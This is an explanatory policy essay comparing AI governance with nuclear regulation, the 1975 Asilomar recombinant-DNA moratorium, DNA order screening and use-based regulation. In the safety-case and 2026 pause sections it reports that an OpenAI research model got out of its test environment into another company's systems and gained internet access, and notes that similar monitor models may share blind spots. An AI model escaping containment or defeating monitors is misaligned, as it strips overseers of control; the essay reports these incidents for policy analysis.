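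The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because a bad accident at one plant could have ruined every other owner. Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are also hostages of each other and should follow the nuclear industry's example. AI companies do share this danger, since a disaster at one would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But most utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies, so they lost little by letting another utility's engineers see how they worked, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods. INPO was also backed by the NRC, which could close a plant that ignored INPO's advice, while no American agency yet licenses AI models.

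The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident. Insurers then would cover only $60 million per plant, and manufacturers did not want to build reactors without more protection. Today each large reactor carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's reactors share the bill, up to a total of about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. This gives every owner a financial interest in the others' safety. The cap is also a subsidy, because a large accident could cost far more. Fukushima has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

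Hatz describes work on similar liability rules for AI, which would name one responsible party, cap its liability and require it to carry insurance. These rules would suit an accident during training quite well, because the developer is the obvious party to hold liable, but would work much less well if someone else downloaded an open-weight model and used it to attack a hospital.

### How safe is nuclear power?

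Our World in Data estimates how many deaths from accidents and air pollution each source of electricity causes per terawatt-hour, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The nuclear figure includes about 430 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths came from the stress of the evacuation. Chernobyl's eventual cancer deaths are much harder to count. The World Health Organization's higher estimate of about 9,000 would raise the nuclear figure to roughly 0.12. Some critics of the industry have estimated up to 60,000, which would raise it to about 0.6, still well below gas.

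The table shows that nuclear power is far safer than fossil fuels, but not that regulation is the reason. A reactor produces no smoke, so it would do better than coal under almost any rules. The contrast between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl is better evidence that regulation helped, because American regulators required the kind of containment building that Chernobyl lacked, and it made an enormous difference. American plants also became more reliable after 1979. A typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Stricter rules, INPO's inspections and growing experience all came in the same period, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

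Too much caution can also kill people. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha studied Germany's decision to close its reactors after Fukushima. They used hourly power plant records to estimate which plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open, and found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. In their 2019 working paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In the version published in 2022, they estimated the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from those deaths, and found that this far outweighed any plausible benefit from avoiding accidents.

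The number of deaths depends on how dangerous a given amount of pollution is, and should fall as Germany closes its coal plants. The study is strong evidence against shutting working reactors while coal plants still run. It is much weaker evidence about safety rules, because Germany closed these reactors by political decision, not because they had failed an inspection.

### Why reactors became so expensive

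American reactors got more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas costs in most industries fall with practice. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even when companies repeated a design. This happened with all four of the most common standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

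Researchers disagree about whether this was inevitable. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected data on 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. They found that the United States was an outlier, since costs had risen much more slowly in many other countries and had fallen steadily in South Korea. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank where two of the researchers worked, points out in a summary of the same title that a single Korean utility designs, builds and runs all the country's plants.

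In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that the study used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. Construction can take more than a decade, so interest is a large part of the actual cost. They also pointed out that costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every country studied, and that the Korean figures came from the utility and had not been independently audited. In *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused different measures, such as the trend in actual costs and the gap between estimated and final costs.

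The critics are right that anyone choosing between power sources has to count interest. But the two sides disagree less about regulation than their tone suggests. Both accept that new rules after Three Mile Island raised American costs, and both think a country's institutions strongly affect costs. South Korea's record has another weakness. In 2012 and 2013, investigators there found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of the savings may have come from poor checking.

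In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke considers new rules for half-built plants the best-documented cause of the rise in American construction costs. Crews had to redo finished work. Reactors that were under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. But this comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the rules, because slow and troubled projects were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened. The St. Lucie 2 reactor in Florida faced the same rule changes, yet it took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt, which the Breakthrough Institute considers relatively competitive.

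American utilities had also started to lose interest before the accident. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of the country's cancelled nuclear projects had been cancelled by then. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates added heavily to the cost of any project that took ten years to build.

Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, made up 72% of the increase in the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant between 1976 and 1987. A government database from the time listed a rush of new safety rules, rework, rigid quality checks and low morale as causes. The cost of the containment building alone more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30% of that rise to safety staff and checks interfering with work on site, and about another 30% to design changes. Most of the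 rest came from productivity losses that no rule directly required, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

That 30% applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3–4% of the cost of a plant, and not to the whole rise in nuclear costs. Even for this building it is probably too low, because safety was one of the reasons for the design changes. Regulation was clearly a major cause of the rise in nuclear costs, but nobody has shown that it was the main one.

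China has kept the cost of nuclear construction under control while building more than 30 reactors at once (Liu, He and colleagues, *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, 2025). Deep Policy Lab's *Nature Comment* (2025) summarises their explanation for the controlled costs as standard designs, components made in China and a coordinated industrial policy. None of these requires a regulator to accept more risk, though stable rules make it much easier to repeat a design.

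### Testing the two lessons

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen blamed the precautionary principle for holding back nuclear power, and called this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society had made in his lifetime. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) estimated that, if the falling costs and rapid construction of the 1960s had continued, the extra reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels.

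That figure depends on treating the 1960s as normal. Koomey and colleagues point out that the early plants were either small demonstration reactors or plants that manufacturers sold at a fixed price, and that neither is a good guide to the cost of the big reactors that followed. The manufacturers lost a lot of money on the fixed-price plants, so those prices understated what the plants cost to build. But Lang would still have a point if the true figure were a tenth of his. People who die of air pollution because nobody built a reactor are much harder to see than the victims of an accident, and nobody blames a safety regulator for their deaths.

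Precaution about nuclear power led to deaths because coal took the place of reactors. The same could happen with AI if slow approval kept a better diagnostic system out of hospitals and patients died of missed cancers. If a new frontier model were delayed by three months, by contrast, its users would keep using the previous one. Expensive rework, the second mechanism in the nuclear case, is also less of a problem for AI. A developer can often add a filter or a monitor to a finished model and release the update to every customer the same day, whereas a reactor builder may have to break up concrete to change a design.

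Delay, however, is a bigger problem for AI than for nuclear power. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, reconsider its radiation limits and rewrite its rules. A month later he dismissed one of its commissioners. Supporters expect the reforms to revive construction, while critics fear that the agency will approve doubtful designs to meet its deadlines. Even the faster timetable would be too slow for AI, because competitors can overtake a frontier model several times in 18 months.

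Some people still want to copy the nuclear approach. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Chen (2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead says releases of frontier models need "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It would also put independent examiners inside companies. The proposal borrows its levels from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear sites. Those categories depend mainly on how much radioactive material a building holds, whereas hazard levels for AI would have to depend on tests of what a model can do.

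### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain requires safety cases for nuclear sites, and it extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after a fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI companies write safety cases too, and that governments might later use them to check whether companies were obeying regulations.

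OpenAI took up the idea in 2026, the year it twice paused some of its training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

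OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, combines this approach with defence in depth. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a model must pass one safety review before staff can use it in ordinary work and another before the public can use it. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or cancel the release. OpenAI relies on four layers: it trains the model to behave as intended, restricts what it can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what it does.

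The biggest difference from nuclear licensing is that OpenAI reviews its own case. An internal advisory group can check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The NRC also stations inspectors at plants, but it chooses them itself and the owner cannot end the arrangement. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules, which could narrow this difference.

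A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and so had missed the fault that destroyed it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on how safety-critical industries use safety cases to improve those for AI. An AI company under commercial pressure has a strong incentive to repeat the Nimrod mistake, and an outside reviewer is more likely to catch it.

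The nuclear calculations are harder to copy than the documents. Reactor engineers know how often a type of pump fails because many similar pumps have run for decades. If an AI evaluator tests a model 10,000 times and sees no dangerous failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. That limit applies only if real requests resemble the tests, and it still allows up to 300 dangerous failures a day for a model that handles a million daily requests. The evaluator has to start again when a new model arrives a few months later.

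Multiplying the failure rates of separate safety layers to estimate overall risk is also less reliable with AI. Unlike a broken pump in a reactor, an AI agent may try several routes past a barrier to finish its task, and a criminal will do so deliberately. In July 2026 an OpenAI research model got out of its isolated test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If one model monitors another similar model, the same trick may defeat both, just as one tsunami flooded generators that were supposed to back each other up.

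Early nuclear regulators didn't have good estimates of how often reactors would fail either. For well over a decade before Rasmussen's study, they licensed commercial reactors by assuming a severe accident and requiring a building strong enough to contain it. This worked because a reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material. An AI developer can do something similar during training by cutting a model off from the internet and limiting the systems it can access. There is no equivalent of the containment building once the model has millions of users, and if its weights are public, the developer cannot even switch it off.

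## What did biologists' self-restraint achieve?

In 1974 biologists were making bacteria with new genes, which might escape from a laboratory and multiply. Nobody could then recall them, much as an AI developer cannot recall model weights once they are public. The scientists doing this work asked one another to stop some of their experiments, and they did. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, agreed on safety rules and resumed the experiments. People who want AI researchers to restrain themselves often cite this episode, and in 2017 some of them held their own conference at Asilomar.

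### From a telephone call to a moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) recounts how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because the bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

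Two years later Herbert Boyer described a method that made recombinant DNA far easier to produce. Scientists who heard his talk wrote to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself.

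Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found that everyone observed this moratorium, although some scientists thought it unnecessary and no law required it. The request was fairly modest. It covered two kinds of experiment, and the letter proposed a conference early the next year to decide what to do next. The committee had kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it.

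### The rules that came out of Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries came to Asilomar, along with 16 journalists and a few lawyers. They argued for three days. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to drop the moratorium. On the third evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained how the courts might treat a scientist whose bacteria made someone ill, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. The organisers worked through the night on a statement, and the next morning all but four or five participants voted for it.

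*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. Its main principle was that an experiment's containment should match its estimated risk. Physical containment meant barriers such as safety cabinets and air locks, and biological containment meant using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

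| Risk | Example | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | None |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff access only | Ordinary strains until safer ones exist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from apes or monkeys into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside | Strains that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
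| High | Making a virulent germ resistant to more antibiotics | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air | Strains that tests have shown cannot grow outside the laboratory |

The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The day after the conference, a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. For one class of weakened bacteria, these required that the added DNA survive outside the laboratory in no more than one cell in 100 million. Ten millilitres of dense culture holds roughly 10 billion bacteria, so spilling that much could still leave about 100 survivors. A 10-litre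 spill could leave 100,000. Weakened bacteria therefore reduced but did not remove the need for physical barriers, and large volumes needed more care.

### Cambridge, and the relaxation of the rules

Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderate-risk work in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected, and in July 1976 the city council banned such experiments for three months and later extended the ban. It also appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. After months of hearings, the board decided that the work could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra precautions, and the council wrote these conditions into local law in early 1977.

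The Boston area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, although Vellucci's critics expected the dispute to drive researchers away. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the local rules helped make this cluster possible. A company that met the published standard knew that its work was acceptable to the city and its neighbours. The Cambridge board is also good evidence that ordinary residents can judge a technical risk sensibly if they have time and access to experts on both sides.

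Members of Congress also drafted bills to regulate the research, but none became law, and by then the evidence suggested that the research was less dangerous than feared. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become dangerous. NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which catch the virus very easily. None of the mice caught it from bacteria carrying a single copy of the virus's DNA. The NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

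### Why the biologists complied

The field was small, and its leaders were asking for restraint. A young scientist who ignored the moratorium would have needed jobs, grants and favourable reviews from those who had signed the letter. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thinks such an agreement would be harder today, because fields are bigger and competition is fiercer.

Public funding also helped, because a laboratory that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH grant. But that threat can't explain why scientists observed the moratorium, which carried no penalty, or why private companies followed the guidelines, which did not bind them. Grace found that companies followed the rules even more strictly than most universities did. They had more money to spend on safety and, as Dworkin had made clear in his talk, could lose a great deal in court.

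Commercial interests existed in 1974, though they were weaker than they soon became. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and that Berg knew of it before the conference. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) says that Berg was horrified, and that the scientists' rules would have looked like a way to get rich if the news had come out. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, in 1976. Still, nobody had a product to sell in 1974, so scientists who paused lost some time and perhaps a discovery, but very little revenue.

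Berg believes people later lost interest in banning the research because of the prospect of profitable products. So companies were willing to follow rules they could afford, but their entry into the field made a stricter policy much less likely. This effect matters more for AI than whether companies can obey safety rules at all.

The last condition was that scientists could test the danger, using a few cages of mice in a secure laboratory to see whether a feared infection happened. The result stayed valid because the laboratory strain did not become more capable every few months. Testing explains how the restrictions ended, but not why they began. In 1974 scientists agreed to stop because they did not know whether the danger was real.

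### Did the rules prevent anything?

Grace concluded that the dangers that prompted the conference were almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether Berg and his colleagues should have known this at the time. The rules did improve general laboratory safety, which had become lax as chemists and physicists with little training in handling germs moved into the field.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)*, which argues for regulating AI, cites the decades of recombinant DNA research without a documented public health incident as evidence that high-risk work can proceed under careful controls. The research did flourish, but if the bacteria were harmless, there would have been no incidents without the controls either, so the safety record is very weak evidence of how well the controls worked. Fredrickson, who ran the NIH when it issued the guidelines, made the same point, insisting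 that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of accidents.

Grace also considers what would have happened if the danger had been real. Suppose a dangerous organism would escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. This would halve the problem if the organism causes a mild stomach ache, but if it could destroy civilisation, the procedures would only delay the disaster by about a month. Only a ban on the experiments would then be enough, and she doubts that the scientists would have banned a large part of their own field's work without strong evidence. Many wanted to continue their work, and several later admitted that people tended to see danger in others' experiments but not in their own.

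Scher and colleagues, who propose an international ban on research that could lead to superintelligence, treat Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions. Asilomar is fair evidence that scientists will accept a narrow prohibition for a few months. The biologists never agreed to anything like the proposed ban, which would stop whole lines of research with no fixed end.

### What the meeting left out

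The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright has criticised them for deliberately excluding military, industrial and medical uses, according to Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again*. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, told Grace that the conference succeeded largely because they had restricted it to scientific questions. Both the criticism and the explanation are probably right. The molecular biologists could agree on laboratory safety precautions, but there is no reason to think they could have agreed on eugenics or on how to respond to the Soviet military.

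The omission of weapons looks especially bad in hindsight. At the end of the conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in their country's secret weapons programme, which was just beginning.

Many scientists also wanted to write the rules before somebody else did. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, said fifty years later that the lawyers had warned the scientists that less sympathetic people would step in if scientists did not take the lead (Michigan Public, 2025). Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation, but the conference did not formally discuss it. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is the idea that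 scientists should govern themselves, rather than any particular rule.

Rules written to avoid regulation can still be good. The threat of outside control and lawsuits gave the biologists a reason to be strict, and the NIH soon turned their promises into conditions for funding. But the same motive makes a company's code of conduct weaker evidence of safety when nobody outside can enforce it.

In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. Cobb, who was there, describes a far more diverse group that could not settle on a single question. The meeting produced 27 statements, called "entreaties", each needing support from only a tenth of the participants. AI conferences tend to resemble this meeting more than the one in 1975, which had one limited question that scientists could settle with a vote.

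### Later pauses in biology

By 2013 scientists had CRISPR, a much more precise tool for editing genes, and in 2015 many of them called for a moratorium on using it to make changes that children would inherit. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He went to prison for three years. Vermeer notes that other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Some scientists then called for a global moratorium, but equally eminent scientists opposed it, partly because the dispute was now about ethics as well as safety. The 2015 appeal had persuaded nearly everyone, but one scientist with a cheap tool and private money was able to defeat it.

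Virologists paused some of their work in January 2012, after two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after about a year. In 2014 the US government went further and suspended funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which might make influenza and some coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the suspension in 2017 and introduced a review system. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous research of this kind and asked for new rules. Officials and scientists have spent much of this time arguing over which experiments count as gain-of-function. A funding ban also doesn't affect laboratories that get their money elsewhere.

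Researchers under pressure to finish their work do not always follow safety rules. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox that had probably escaped from a nearby laboratory. According to a Hoover Institution paper, World Health Organization inspectors had already told the laboratory that its conditions were unsafe, and its staff were hurrying to complete their research before it closed.

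The warning about "mirror life" is a more hopeful case. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things use almost entirely one. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed it would be safe. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had herself worked towards making mirror cells. At the 2025 meeting, according to Connecticut Public (2025), she said that building something that does not exist in nature is very different from mixing the properties of known organisms, as in 1975.

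Restraint is relatively easy with mirror bacteria, because nobody can build one yet, few laboratories are close, and no company depends on one for its income. Useful mirror molecules can also be made without a living cell. Cobb concludes from such cases that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI it is already too late to do much. The second conclusion is too strong, since the chemical industry was enormous when its companies lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention. But almost none of those companies sold the weapons they were giving up, whereas AI companies depend on frontier models for their income.

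### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists now buy much of their DNA from companies that make it to order. Someone trying to recreate a dangerous virus might do the same, so many suppliers compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The largest suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders this way voluntarily. Screening costs the consortium's members money, and a supplier that does not screen can charge less and deliver sooner.

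Screening of DNA orders has serious gaps. In a test that the FBI knew about, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. A buyer can also split an order between companies that don't share information about orders, or buy a benchtop machine and make short pieces at home. AI tools can redesign a toxin so that it no longer resembles the entry in the screening database. Researchers at Microsoft found this weakness in commercial screening software and helped suppliers fix most of it in 2025.

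Like the 1976 guidelines, American screening rules have worked through government funding. A federal framework published in 2024 told researchers with government funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the beginning of 2026 no federal law required every supplier to screen. A Senate bill introduced early that year would require it, and the European Commission had proposed a similar duty in December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warned that biotechnology was advancing faster than the weak international arrangements meant to keep it safe. Screening is an example, because a buyer can order from a country with no rules.

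DNA screening is in one way a better precedent for AI companies than Asilomar, because it involves businesses with paying customers. Fifteen years of voluntary screening made good practice common among the leading suppliers, but enough of the others did not screen orders that a determined buyer could still obtain dangerous DNA.

### The Asilomar AI Principles and the pause letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation focused on risks from technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed them. One principle asked developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The 1975 statement specified which experiments needed an air lock, but a developer could sign the 2017 principles without changing anything it did, and no funder made them a condition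 of support.

The same institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to step in if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company within four months. Vermeer says the letter was "promptly ignored", even by many of its authors and signatories.

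The 2023 letter may well have helped to get governments to pay attention to the subject, but as a call for a moratorium it lacked most of what Berg's letter had. Berg and his co-signers were giving up their own experiments, while most people who signed in 2023 had no frontier training run to stop. The biologists had also named particular experiments and a trusted body to organize the next step. Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to work until people agree on the risk, but that a serious incident could change this.

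### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Axios reported that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the account OpenAI published in November, its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

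These pauses resemble 1974 more closely than the 2023 letter does. The people doing the work stopped over a particular danger and resumed with better containment. The pauses also show that a company will sometimes stop even with a great deal of money at stake. But OpenAI decided by itself when the danger had passed, and its rivals were free to carry on.

The September pause lasted 11 days, and the biologists' moratorium lasted about seven months. The best open-weight model is only about three months behind the best closed ones, so a company that paused development for seven months could expect free open-weight models to overtake its own, unless the developers of those models paused too. A biologist in 1974 risked losing a discovery to a rival, but knew that the rivals had also stopped.

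AI does have a small community in the sense that only a handful of companies train frontier models, and their leaders could all meet in one room. But a biologist could put off an experiment on her own authority, while an AI researcher who refuses to work on a training run is usually replaced. The companies also answer to investors and work in rival countries, and they worry that agreeing to slow down together could violate American competition law. The National Academy of Sciences didn't have that worry when it convened biologists in 1974.

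No public body pays for most frontier AI research, so none can make safety rules a condition of funding across the field, as the NIH did for recombinant DNA research. Governments would have to use other forms of pressure, such as restricting chip exports, attaching conditions to public contracts or requiring a licence to sell AI systems.

Testing AI models is harder than testing bacteria was, because evaluators have to repeat the tests for each new model. They can measure whether a model is able to break into a computer, much as the NIH could check whether bacteria made mice ill. AI developers have mostly tightened loose rules after something went wrong, whereas the NIH could start with strict rules and relax them as the evidence came in.

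Of the conditions behind biologists' self-restraint, fear of lawsuits and stricter laws applies best to AI. It helped restrain scientists at Asilomar and the companies that followed them, and AI companies have far more money to lose in court. Like liability rules borrowed from nuclear power, it works less well when the harm comes from a downloaded model. It is also weak when the harm spreads across a whole society.

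## Are electricity, the internet and encryption better precedents?

An inspector can describe what makes a reactor or a laboratory germ dangerous and look for it. Electricity, the internet and encryption, by contrast, are part of nearly everything people do, so governments mostly regulate particular uses of them. Several scholars think governments should treat AI the same way, with hospital regulators checking medical AI and bank regulators checking AI that decides on loans.

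### The case for governing AI use by use

Horowitz and Kahn give three reasons for keeping AI out of a nuclear framework. AI has far more uses, most of them commercial, and even armies will use it largely for jobs like planning and maintenance. It is also software, which people can copy without limit, so suppliers can't ration it as they ration plutonium. Finally, AI's strategic value grows gradually as the technology improves, as the combustion engine's did. Nuclear weapons differ because a country either has one or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other governments treat that country.

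If AI's value is a matter of degree, falling slightly behind is much less frightening than lacking the atomic bomb was in 1946, and countries have less reason to race or to sabotage a rival. Horowitz and Kahn accept that a superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

They would rely mainly on existing bodies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the UN's aviation and telecommunications agencies. Governing by use can still mean requiring approval before sale. The FDA, for example, keeps a new drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective.

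But some harms don't belong to any sector. A bank's regulator can check its lending model, but no industry regulator supervises a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to help make a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn reply that more physics PhDs would also make weapons easier to build, and that governments don't regulate degrees as weapons. The comparison is weak because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, while a model can help everyone who has access to it.

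The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026) that AI is closer to industrialisation than to a nuclear bomb. He was responding to a dispute over military AI. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. One commentator argued that no government would let a private maker of nuclear weapons dictate terms to its army. Patel replied that industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, and that free societies restricted those weapons without giving the state a right to seize any factory it wanted.

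Patel counts nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation, but the United States did much more than restrict their use. The weapons depended on a scarce ingredient, fissionable material, and Vermeer notes that the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a government commission ownership of all of it.

Patel also gives mass surveillance as an example of a use that existing law barely covers. American agencies can buy much personal data without a warrant, but they have never had enough staff to review it all. He estimates that AI could examine a frame every ten seconds from each of the country's 100 million surveillance cameras for about $30 billion a year, and expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Governing by use would therefore require new laws, including some that restrain the government. His argument against state control also assumes that many companies will have comparable AI.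 If one company gained an insurmountable lead, he agrees that it should not remain in private hands.

### Has AI spread slowly?

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect the change to take decades because, after a method is invented, companies have to build products with it and people have to change how they work.

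Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and reorganised the work. Safety concerns also slow adoption. One AI tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

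By 2026 many more Americans were using AI, though for only a small part of the working day.

| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 45% (August 2024) | 62% (May 2026) |
| Share of work hours assisted by it | 4.1% (mid-2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Share of work hours saved | 1.6% (mid-2024) | 2.2% (spring 2026) |
| Businesses using AI for any purpose | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
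| Businesses with at least 250 employees using AI | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |

The figures for individuals come from a national survey, reported in the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) and its *Does generative AI save time at work?* The business figures come from the Census Bureau, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Other surveys find much higher use. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI, but over a third of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

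AI use has not yet had much effect on most companies. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 95.7% of businesses in the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026 said AI had not changed how many people they employed.

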